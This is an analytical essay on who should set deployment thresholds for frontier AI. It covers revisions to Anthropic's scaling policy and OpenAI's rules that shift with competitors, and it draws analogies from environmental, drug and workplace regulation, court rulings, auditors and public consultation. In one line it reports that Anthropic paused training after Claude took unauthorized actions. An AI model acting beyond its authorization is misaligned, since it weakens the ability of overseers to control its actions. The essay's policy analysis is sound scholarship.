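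The October 2024 revision weakened a threshold for models that can copy themselves and survive without human help. Reaching it had automatically triggered stricter safeguards, but under the revision it became a "checkpoint" that triggered further tests and faster preparation. Anthropic justified the change by claiming to know more than before. It explained that it had chosen the threshold partly to have something in place while it learned about the threats, and that it no longer believed this level of ability needed ASL-3 safeguards.

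The same revision extended the maximum time between full rounds of tests from three months to six. Anthropic disclosed that it had finished its latest round three days late, and said a longer interval would avoid rushed, lower-quality tests. This argument is partly about the quality of the tests and partly about the work of running them. The three-day delay did little harm, but three more months could matter much more when models improve quickly. The company also dropped a requirement to show a sixfold safety buffer, because it could not confidently predict one with its methods.

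#### The insider exclusion

Version 2.2 took effect on 14 May 2025 and changed one footnote. The ASL-3 security standard already did not require the company to be able to stop theft by "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders." The revised footnote extended this exclusion to all sophisticated insiders and any insider working for a state.

Anthropic argued that the main biological danger at this level came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that a widely shared jailbreak was more likely to cause this than a theft. It added that few employees would be able to steal a model. The argument is plausible, but Anthropic narrowed the ASL-3 standard just eight days before it had to declare that it met it. On 22 May, it announced that it was applying the standard to Claude Opus 4. An outsider cannot tell whether Anthropic made the change because it had learned something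 about the risk of theft or because it had found that it could not stop its own experts from stealing a model in time.

#### The end of the pause commitment

The February 2026 rewrite, version 3.0, was the largest change, because it dropped the implied commitment to pause when safeguards were not ready. Anthropic gave three reasons:

- Its thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Models passed most of the quick biology tests, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but slower studies had not shown that it was high.
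- Governments had become more interested in competitiveness than in safety.
- The company might be unable to meet the strictest requirements alone. RAND had described its highest level of security for AI models as "currently not possible".

Anthropic said it could have kept the old structure by defining the higher safeguards so that they were easy to meet, but that this would have undermined the policy's purpose.

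Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, also argued that if a company must stop work whenever it finds that a model is dangerous, its staff come under pressure to find that it is not. He thought it very hard to write a rigid promise years ahead without committing the company to the wrong measures. He also believed that a pause by one company would persuade few people while the evidence of danger remained ambiguous, and that it was better to revise the policy openly than to abandon it at the last moment.

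Later events give the argument about honesty some support. In November 2026 Anthropic declared that it had met its threshold for automated research, although it could have kept calling the evidence uncertain. It might have been slower to declare this under the old policy. But the declaration also had less serious consequences for the company, because meeting the threshold no longer calls for a halt.

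Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund reviewed the rewrite for GovAI, an AI policy research organisation. They worried most that Anthropic had become more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. In their view, a pause would have been a believable warning because it would have hurt the company, while a report in which the company calls the risk unacceptable but still defends the release would attract less attention. They also reported that some people had lost trust in Anthropic, which had let readers think the commitment was more binding than it was. Other developers, they added, might use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own policies. They argued that if the problem is that no company can act alone, Anthropic should have been pushing harder for regulation.

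Their first reaction was negative, but it improved as they studied the details. They had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and preferred an honest policy to a promise the company would not keep. They valued the new Risk Reports, which cover some models that the company uses only internally, and noted that Anthropic had not lowered any safeguard already in place. They concluded that whether the change does more good than harm depends on how Anthropic carries it out and how its competitors respond.

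#### Five versions of one threshold

The threshold for automated AI research has changed more often than any other:

| Date | What would meet the threshold |
|---|---|
| October 2024 | A model that can significantly advance AI development |
| March 2025 | Two levels: a model that can do all the work of an entry-level researcher, and one that can dramatically accelerate progress |
| February 2026 | One level: a model that can compress two years of 2018–2024 progress into one |
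| April 2026 | The same, with "progress" defined as AI's overall capabilities and not researchers' productivity |
| July 2026 | Progress must be twice as fast as Anthropic would expect without much help from AI, and twice the fastest extended pace it has seen without such help |

The July wording makes clear that AI does not meet the threshold just by preventing a slowdown, a question that earlier versions left open. Suppose progress would have fallen to half its old pace without AI, but AI kept it steady. The pace would be double what it would have been without AI, but the threshold would not be met. Anthropic explained that it wants to detect the start of a process in which each improvement speeds up the next, and a steady pace gives little reason to expect one. It admitted that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

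This reason fits the threshold's stated purpose, but the timing raises doubts. The new wording took effect on 8 July, and METR later found it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the threshold by 15 July. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not see the private evidence, concluded from METR's public report that the company appeared to have crossed it already, in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026). Nothing published shows that the July wording changed the result, but readers can't rule it out because METR had to leave out most of its most informative evidence.

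Anthropic may also learn too late that it has crossed the threshold. Zinner tracked the changing wording of the company's investor filings. On 26 October the company warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. A week later it added that this had already happened.

### Lines that move with rivals

Some companies plan for their thresholds or safeguards to change when a competitor's do. In its April 2025 Preparedness Framework, OpenAI said it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risks had changed, publicly announce the adjustment, judge that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the competitor's.

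The last condition still allows OpenAI to weaken its safeguards a lot. If a rival's filters stop 60% of dangerous requests and OpenAI's stop 95%, OpenAI could lower its own to 65% and remain more protective. The condition on overall risk ought to prevent this, but OpenAI itself judges whether that condition is met.

Anthropic had a similar escape clause. According to GovAI, the 2023 version applied only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a catastrophe. The 2024 version let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protection.

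The 2026 rewrite turned this around. Anthropic now starts from more modest safeguards and promises to do more in certain situations, all of which concern competitors:

- If it has clear evidence that it is well ahead in building a model that can automate research, it will delay as needed until it can argue strongly that it has contained the risk of catastrophe.
- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will delay as needed until it matches them.
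- If a competitor adopts a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay.

The change matters most when Anthropic is unsure what its competitors are doing, which the company expects to happen often. Under the new commitments, this uncertainty leaves the more modest safeguards in place, rather than the stricter ones required by the old clause. A single careless competitor also prevents the second commitment from applying.

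#### Does a pause by one company make things worse?

Anthropic defends this approach with a collective action argument. The danger to society comes from all developers together. If only the careful developers stop, the careless ones set the pace, and the careful ones lose their influence and their ability to do safety research. A pause by one company could therefore make the world less safe.

Whether it would depends on how many users the other companies gain. Suppose that three developers have the same number of users, and that risk is proportional to use. The careful developer's models add 1 in 1,000 to the yearly chance of a catastrophe, and each rival's add 3 in 1,000, so the total is about 7 in 1,000. If the careful developer withdraws its models and a fraction *f* of its users switch to the rivals, the total becomes

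6 + 3*f* in 1,000.

If everyone switches, the risk rises to 9 in 1,000. If fewer than a third do, it falls below 7 in 1,000. The argument therefore works best for a company that is much safer than its rivals and easy to replace, and less well for one that is only slightly safer or whose models no rival can match.

The calculation leaves out the safety research that a paused company might not do, which favours Anthropic's position, and the effect on the race itself, which favours a pause. Amodei accepts that a leading company accelerates the whole field, but believes it can also pull competitors towards safer practices, which he calls a "race to the top". Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objected that Anthropic also encourages its competitors to race towards superintelligence, and that a company could set a good example from second place.

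Anthropic's recent conduct suggests that a company has more room to slow down than the argument implies. Axios published *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (Mills and Sabin, 2026) on 1 September. Later that month, Amodei called for slower progress in AI capabilities so that safety work could keep up, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). In November he announced that the company had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve security and alignment, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). When a model advances the frontier, the company will also try waiting 14 days before using it for research on making later models more capable. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported that it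 had also paused the general release of new advanced models.

No rival had to agree to any of this, but six weeks is much shorter than an open-ended halt. Amodei called it very substantial in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and Anthropic would probably lose its position if it paused for a year. The evidence suggests that a company could promise short delays by itself, and that the collective action argument gets stronger as the delay gets longer.

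The argument is also weak because every developer can use it. If each continues because the others would, nobody stops, even if all would prefer to. This problem is a good reason for rules that bind everyone, and Amodei proposed some in November, including a speed limit on AI that improves itself. It is a weaker reason to give up a conditional promise, since a promise to pause if the others do would restrict the company little while they refuse.

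### What can protect a revision from abuse?

The three histories differ in how easily someone could have noticed and opposed a bad change.

| Safeguard | Fine-particle limit | Shuttle O-rings | Anthropic's policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published reasons | Yes, and a court can find them inadequate | No, only internal records | Yes, in a list of changes |
| Notice before the change takes effect | A public proposal and time for comments | None | Publication by the day it takes effect |
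| Outside approval | No, but advisers comment and courts can overturn the decision | No, NASA could waive its own constraint | No, the board approves after consulting the Trust |
| Bar on changes while a case is pending | No, the 2024 limit applied to pending permit applications | No | No |

Published reasons for a revision are most useful when the old rule remains available alongside the new one. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* keeps the original wording and target date of each safety goal that the company has completed or significantly changed, so readers can see whether Anthropic met the goal or made it easier. In October 2026, for example, the company archived a filter-testing goal that it had completed almost three months early.

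California requires large developers to publish any material change to their safety frameworks, with a justification, within 30 days. Developers can therefore explain a change after making it, and the law does not let an official reject the change. Anthropic keeps a separate document for its legal duties, so the requirement may not cover changes to its scaling policy.

Advance notice gives critics time to find mistakes before anyone relies on the new rule. After version 3.0 appeared, Anthropic changed its definition of faster progress because readers had found it unclear. A month of comments beforehand might have caught the problem. Notice also causes delay, and a company that discovers a test misses a serious danger should not have to wait a month to replace the test.

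Outside approval is the most direct check on self-interest, because the company or agency that bears the cost of a limit no longer has the final say on loosening it. But the outsider needs enough information to judge the reason for the change and enough independence to refuse it. The EPA's advisers had the information, but administrations of both parties dismissed them.

A rule against changing a standard while a case is pending would have covered Anthropic's insider exclusion. Drug companies already have some protection against such changes if they obtain a special protocol assessment, the FDA's written agreement on a trial's design. A strict rule could force an assessor to keep using a test known to be faulty, so the rule could instead apply only to changes that make approval easier. If that is still too rigid, the assessor could judge the pending case under both versions and publish both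 results. If Anthropic had done this in May 2025, readers would have known whether Opus 4's security met the old standard as well as the new one.

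## Who should hold the authority to draw the line?

At least six parties could set a deployment threshold: the developer, an expert agency, the legislature, the courts, a private auditor, or the people who would bear the risk. Each has an advantage the others lack. A developer usually knows its product best, for example, while a legislature has a stronger claim to decide for everyone. Most countries therefore divide the authority, and much of the argument is about who should make the final decision.

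### How incentives move the line

Suppose a self-steering ferry would bring an island a benefit (*B*) of 10 if all goes well, and an accident would cause a loss (*L*) of 90. By the formula *B*/(*B* + *L*), the ferry is worth having if the chance of an accident is below 10%. A ferry operator who does not bear all the harm of an accident may count only part of the loss and accept too much risk. An official who gets the blame for accidents may count only part of the benefit and accept too little.

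| Who decides | Benefit counted | Loss counted | Cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone who counts everything | 10 | 90 | 10% |
| An operator who keeps half the benefit and pays a tenth of the damage | 5 | 9 | 36% |
| An official who takes the blame for any accident but gets credit for a tenth of the benefit | 1 | 90 | 1.1% |

The operator would launch a ferry with a 20% chance of an accident, although the island would be better off without it. The official would refuse one with a 5% chance, and the island would lose a useful ferry.

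When an official wrongly refuses to license a ferry, the mistake is harder to notice than an accident, because nobody can identify the patient who would have reached the hospital in time. After an accident, newspapers can name the victims and the person who signed the licence.

The economist Sam Peltzman tried to measure this hidden harm in a 1973 study of the 1962 law that made American drug companies prove effectiveness. The number of new drugs had fallen from about 40 a year to about 16. Peltzman used earlier market trends to estimate how many there would have been without the law, and blamed the law for nearly all of the fall. He found little sign that the newer drugs worked better than the older ones. He concluded that the law did patients more harm than good, and that the net harm was about the same as that of a 5–10% tax on prescriptions.

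Critics pointed out that the fall began before 1962 and also occurred in Britain, which had no such law. A later comparison of the two countries still found a steeper fall in America, so the law probably explains part of it. Peltzman also seems to have underrated the benefits. By 1984, the FDA had found 1,051 of 3,443 products ineffective in its review of drugs it had approved before 1962. The evidence supports his claim that delay has a real cost, but not his conclusion that the cost exceeds the benefit.

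The Washington Examiner's *Trump should keep AI free from bureaucratic control* (2026) applies the same argument to AI, warning that government approval would hold back useful applications as it has held back medicines. The comparison is fair about delay. But a bad drug mostly harms the people who take it, while a model that helps someone make a biological weapon could harm people who never used it. The loss from a wrong approval may therefore be much larger for AI, which would justify a stricter cut-off.

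### The developer

A developer can often see a danger before anyone else, and can act on it without waiting for a new law. *Kicking the Tires* (Ball and Frazier, 2026) describes how Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from the public in the spring of 2026 because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Some people dismissed this as publicity. Britain's AI Security Institute then found that the model could, with some reliability, carry out a 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take a person about 20 hours.

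The main objection is that the developer is in the operator's position in the table. It gains from a release and does not bear all the harm. Even a perfectly honest company would be accepting risks on behalf of people who never agreed to them.

Making developers legally liable for the damage they cause would bring their cut-off closer to the right one for moderate harms. But a company worth $50 billion cannot pay for a $500 billion disaster, so it would still ignore most of the loss in the cases that matter most. Compulsory insurance would reduce this problem if any insurer were willing to cover so much.

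### An expert agency

An agency can employ specialists who compare every developer's products and earn nothing from a sale. It can also use classified information about threats. Critics say it will be slow, and the table suggests it will also be too cautious. The Center for Data Innovation's *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety* (2026) notes that American regulators take five to nine years to review the safety of new aircraft, while AI developers often produce a new model within months.

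An agency can work faster if it has enough money and a deadline. In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge drug companies fees to hire more reviewers if the agency agreed to meet target dates, and the typical review time roughly halved over the decade. But a deadline can lead to hasty approvals. In 2008 the political scientist Daniel Carpenter and his colleagues found that drugs approved just before a deadline were more likely to have safety problems later, although the FDA disputed some of their data. A 30-day limit on testing an AI model could also lead to hasty approvals if the testers are short of staff.

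Political pressure is a more serious problem. American presidents of both parties have dismissed the scientists who advise on air quality, and an agency inside the Commerce Department would be at least as vulnerable.

### Can an agency separate the science from the decision?

One proposed protection is to have one group estimate the risk and another decide whether it is acceptable. In the early 1980s Congress asked for a study of this idea. The National Research Council published it in 1983 as *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government*, usually called the Red Book.

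It defined risk assessment as the use of facts to describe the health effects of a hazard, and risk management as the choice of what to do about them. For a chemical, an assessment has up to four steps:

1. Hazard identification: does the chemical cause cancer or some other illness?
2. Dose-response assessment: how does the chance of illness rise with the dose?
3. Exposure assessment: how large a dose do people receive?
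4. Risk characterization: how much illness will result, and how uncertain is the estimate?

Politics, cost and engineering enter only at the management stage. The committee wanted agencies to keep a "clear conceptual distinction" between assessment and management, but it opposed moving assessment to a separate organisation. It thought the basic problem was a shortage of data, which no reorganisation would fix. A separate body might also deliver its reports too late or study questions the regulator did not need answered.

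The committee also doubted that a clean separation was possible. One chapter, *The Nature of Risk Assessment*, lists 25 points where an assessor must use judgment in deciding whether a chemical is a hazard, and 13 more in estimating the effect of the dose. In one case, scientists used three mathematical models to estimate the dose of a chemical that would give cancer to one rat in a million. The answers were 0.03, 0.04 and 2.7 parts per billion, a 90-fold range. An assessor who picks the most cautious model without a scientific reason to prefer it has made a policy choice.

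The Red Book recommended that agencies make such choices in advance. A written guideline would set a default model for all chemicals and allow exceptions where the evidence justified them. Choosing the default still requires a value judgment, but outsiders can see and criticise it. An agency would also find it harder to use a cautious model for a chemical it wants to restrict and a lenient one for a chemical it wants to leave alone. The EPA says it has built the Red Book's principles into its practice.

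Some critics think even this leaves too much to the assessors. The argument from inductive risk applies to small decisions that no guideline can fully anticipate, such as how to classify a doubtful tumour. In 1996 another National Research Council committee argued that values also affect which harms an assessment covers. If the engineers study only deaths, they won't learn how the ferry affects fishing. The committee wanted the people affected to take part from the beginning, not just comment on the results.

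These criticisms are good reasons to open the assessment to outside scrutiny, but they do not make the distinction useless. An AI agency could publish rules on how many attempts its testers should make and how they should treat a model that seems to recognise a test. A reader could then tell whether an alarming result came from the model or from a strict rule.

### The legislature

A legislature can weigh benefits and risks that have no common unit, such as cheaper medicine and a small chance of disaster, and voters can remove its members if they dislike the decision. But legislators rarely have the time or expertise to set a detailed threshold, and they can be slow to correct a bad one.

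Congress drew a precise line in 1958, when it banned any food additive that caused cancer in people or animals, whatever the dose. Laboratories then learned to detect smaller and smaller traces, so the ban began to cover risks that few scientists considered important. In 1977 the FDA moved to ban the sweetener saccharin after studies on rats, and Congress suspended the ban before the end of the year. In 1996 Congress replaced the fixed line for pesticide residues with a graded principle, which required "a reasonable certainty" of no harm.

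A legislature can avoid this problem by choosing the principle and leaving the number to an agency. The American Constitution gives legislative power to Congress alone, so Congress can delegate this choice only if it gives the agency an "intelligible principle" to follow.

The Supreme Court's *Whitman v. American Trucking Associations, Inc.* (2001), the air-pollution case, shows how little detail the required principle needs. The Court had never required a statute to specify how much of a harm is too much, even for pollutants that do some harm at any level. The word "requisite" was enough, because the Court read it to mean sufficient but not more than necessary. The Court had found the required principle missing in only two statutes, both in 1935.

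How much guidance Congress must give depends on how much power it hands over. The Supreme Court said Congress could let the EPA define "country elevators", a type of grain store, without any direction, but had to give substantial guidance on standards that affect the whole economy. A law against releasing AI models that pose an "unreasonable risk" to public safety would probably pass this test. But a legislature that writes only those words leaves the hardest value judgment to unelected officials.

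### The courts

Judges usually have no stake in a product. They hear both sides and have to explain their decisions. But most are not scientists, and they see a threshold only when somebody sues over it. They can avoid some of this difficulty by checking how an agency set the threshold rather than setting it themselves.

The Supreme Court took roughly this approach in the 1980 *Benzene* case. Benzene is an industrial chemical that causes leukaemia at high doses. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) presumed that no dose of a carcinogen was safe unless someone clearly proved otherwise, and it set limits as low as industry could feasibly meet. In 1978 it cut the limit for benzene in workplace air from 10 parts per million to 1 without having found that workers faced a significant risk at 10.

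The Court struck down the new limit. According to *The Benzene Case*, a law review article, Justice John Paul Stevens had told a lawyer at the hearing, "If you win this case, somebody may die as a result." He then wrote the lead opinion in the industry's favour. He reasoned that "safe" does not mean "risk-free", so OSHA must find a significant risk before imposing a stricter limit.

Stevens gave two examples of what "significant" might mean. A one-in-a-billion chance of dying of cancer from a drink of chlorinated water clearly would not count. If regularly breathing petrol vapour containing 2% benzene had a one-in-a-thousand chance of killing someone, a reasonable person might well consider that significant. The two risks differ by a factor of a million. Only three of the nine justices joined that part of the opinion.

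The industry's own evidence fell close to the upper figure. A witness had estimated that existing exposures would cause at most two deaths every six years among 30,000 workers. Over a 45-year career, that comes to

2/30,000 × 45/6 = 1 in 2,000.

OSHA could perhaps have called this risk significant, but it had not tried to. Stevens stressed that the agency did not need scientific certainty and could lean towards overprotection where the evidence was uncertain. He agreed with Justice Thurgood Marshall's dissent that deciding what level of risk was significant would be largely a matter of policy.

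Justice William Rehnquist objected to the statute itself because, in his view, it gave OSHA "absolutely no indication where on the continuum of relative safety" to set the limit. The other justices did not accept that argument.

In 1987 OSHA estimated that exposure to 10 parts per million of benzene over a working life would cause about 95 extra leukaemia deaths per 1,000 workers, and it again set the limit at 1 part per million. The Court had made OSHA justify the limit, but workers spent seven more years under the old one.

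For 40 years after 1984, courts generally accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. The Supreme Court's *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) ended that practice, and judges must now decide for themselves what a statute means. According to The Regulatory Review's *The End of the Chevron Era*, the decision's main premise is that every statute has a single best reading.

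That premise fits badly with a word like "safe", which has borderline cases that a dictionary can't settle. But the Court accepted that the best reading of a law may be that Congress gave the agency a choice, as when the law uses words such as "appropriate" or "reasonable" or tells the agency to define a term. One of the Court's examples is a law that requires the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to define "substantial safety hazard". In such cases, judges check that the agency has stayed within its powers and given good reasons.

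The wording of an AI law could therefore decide who sets the threshold. If Congress banned models that pose a "catastrophic risk" and said nothing more, a developer could argue in court about what the phrase means. If Congress added "as defined by the agency", a developer who challenged the definition would have to show that it was outside the agency's authority or poorly reasoned.

### Private auditors

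A government can also license private companies to check developers. Two members of Congress, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, have drafted bills that would create such auditors for AI, called independent verification organisations. In *Check Before Launch*, Sexton (2026) summarises the argument of Dean Ball, one of the two writers on Mythos, that private auditors would provide oversight without giving up the speed of private business and keep some decisions away from the White House.

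Because the developer pays the auditor, the auditor may be lenient in the hope of being hired again. An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests how serious this problem is and how to reduce it. Factories there chose and paid the firms that measured their pollution, and the firms regularly reported readings just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. Esther Duflo and her colleagues assigned auditors to some factories at random, paid them from a central fund and had others repeat some of the measurements. These auditors reported much more truthfully, and the factories they audited then cut their pollution.

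AI auditors could work under similar rules, though only a few firms may have the skill to test a leading model. Better pay arrangements would not address Sexton's other objection, that the bills never require anyone, public or private, to decide before a release whether a model should be blocked.

### The affected public

The people who would be hurt by an accident have a strong claim to a say in how much risk they face. Finland gives them that say by requiring the consent of the municipality that will host a nuclear waste store. In 2000, after the radiation safety authority had reviewed the plan, the council of Eurajoki, a small town that already had two reactors, voted 20 to 7 in favour of a permanent store. Parliament approved the plan in 2001.

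A town council can speak for the people affected by a hazard in one place. An AI model could affect people anywhere, so no council can represent them all, and requiring everyone to agree would stop every release. The usual substitutes are surveys and small groups that deliberate on behalf of everyone else.

Surveys show broad support for outside control. In a British survey published in 2025 by the Ada Lovelace and Alan Turing institutes, 88% of people thought it important that the government or regulators could stop the use of an AI product that posed a risk of serious harm. More than 75% wanted government or independent regulators, not private companies alone, to oversee AI safety. In a Gallup poll of Americans the same year, 80% wanted rules on AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, and 9% preferred the fastest possible development.

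These answers are fairly good evidence about who people think should decide. We can learn almost nothing from them about where the line should be, because nobody was asked to choose between a risk of 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000, and most people have not studied the subject.

Deliberation partly answers this objection, because participants hear from experts and have time to argue. From 2002, NICE, the body that decides which treatments the English health service should fund, consulted a Citizens Council of 30 members of the public. In 2006 most members thought NICE should sometimes pay extra to save an identifiable person in immediate danger of death. The experts at NICE had the final say on this value judgment, and they declined to adopt the rule because the money would come from other patients whom nobody could identify.

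### The dispute over AI

Writing a month before the June 2026 executive order, Ball and Frazier found no law that clearly let the president make developers submit their models for review. They proposed that companies voluntarily give CAISI, the government's testing body, two or three weeks with a model before release. If CAISI found a serious hacking threat, the government could pay to help hospitals, local authorities and others repair their systems. A bad result would trigger better defences, so nobody would have to decide whether the model was safe enough to sell. Companies would cooperate partly to avoid blame for an attack and partly to avoid compulsory rules.

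Sexton, who works for the centre-left think tank Third Way, replies that a company can leave a voluntary scheme whenever it likes. He wants vetting to be compulsory, and models that fail it to be barred from release. He thinks any decision to block a model should have a time limit and be reversible where possible. He would also raise CAISI's budget from $15 million to at least $100 million a year. He answers the complaint that this would give the government a veto by saying it already has one, since it took Anthropic's Fable 5 offline in June without a systematic evaluation.

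Londoño (2026), of the libertarian Cato Institute, draws a different lesson from the same episode in *The White House’s Approach to Frontier AI Might Be Worse*. He opposes pre-approval because he expects the industry to capture the agency and politicians to use it against companies they dislike. But he considers the present arrangement worse in some ways than a formal licence, because a licensing agency has to act on technical grounds, publish its reasons and allow appeals. He and Sexton disagree about vetting, but both want Congress to write the rules. Representative Sam Liccardo agrees that a "well-functioning legislature — if we had one" would bring order (Liccardo, 2026, *AI doesn’t need a regulator. It needs a referee*).

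The American Enterprise Institute's *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy* argues that no government could certify a model as safe when the model's own developers cannot predict its failures, so a certificate would give "at most a false sense of security". This is a good argument against promising too much, but a certificate could be limited to a narrower claim, such as that the model stayed below a published limit in specified tests. Sexton himself calls a finding of safety an assessment rather than a scientific fact.

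The institute also warns that complying with pre-release rules is expensive, which would be hardest on small companies. But small companies can lose out under a voluntary scheme too. In *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, Stan (2026) reported that more than 25 organisations from the left and right had asked the White House to publish its review framework. Officials had shown it to selected companies but mostly left out smaller and open-source developers.

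Anthropic's scaling policy accepts that third parties should probably judge developers' safety arguments. This is a significant concession from a company that would itself be judged, although rules that also bound its competitors would help it commercially. But its leaked draft bill would give outsiders less power, because an evaluator who found a safety argument inadequate but saw no imminent catastrophe could not stop the release.
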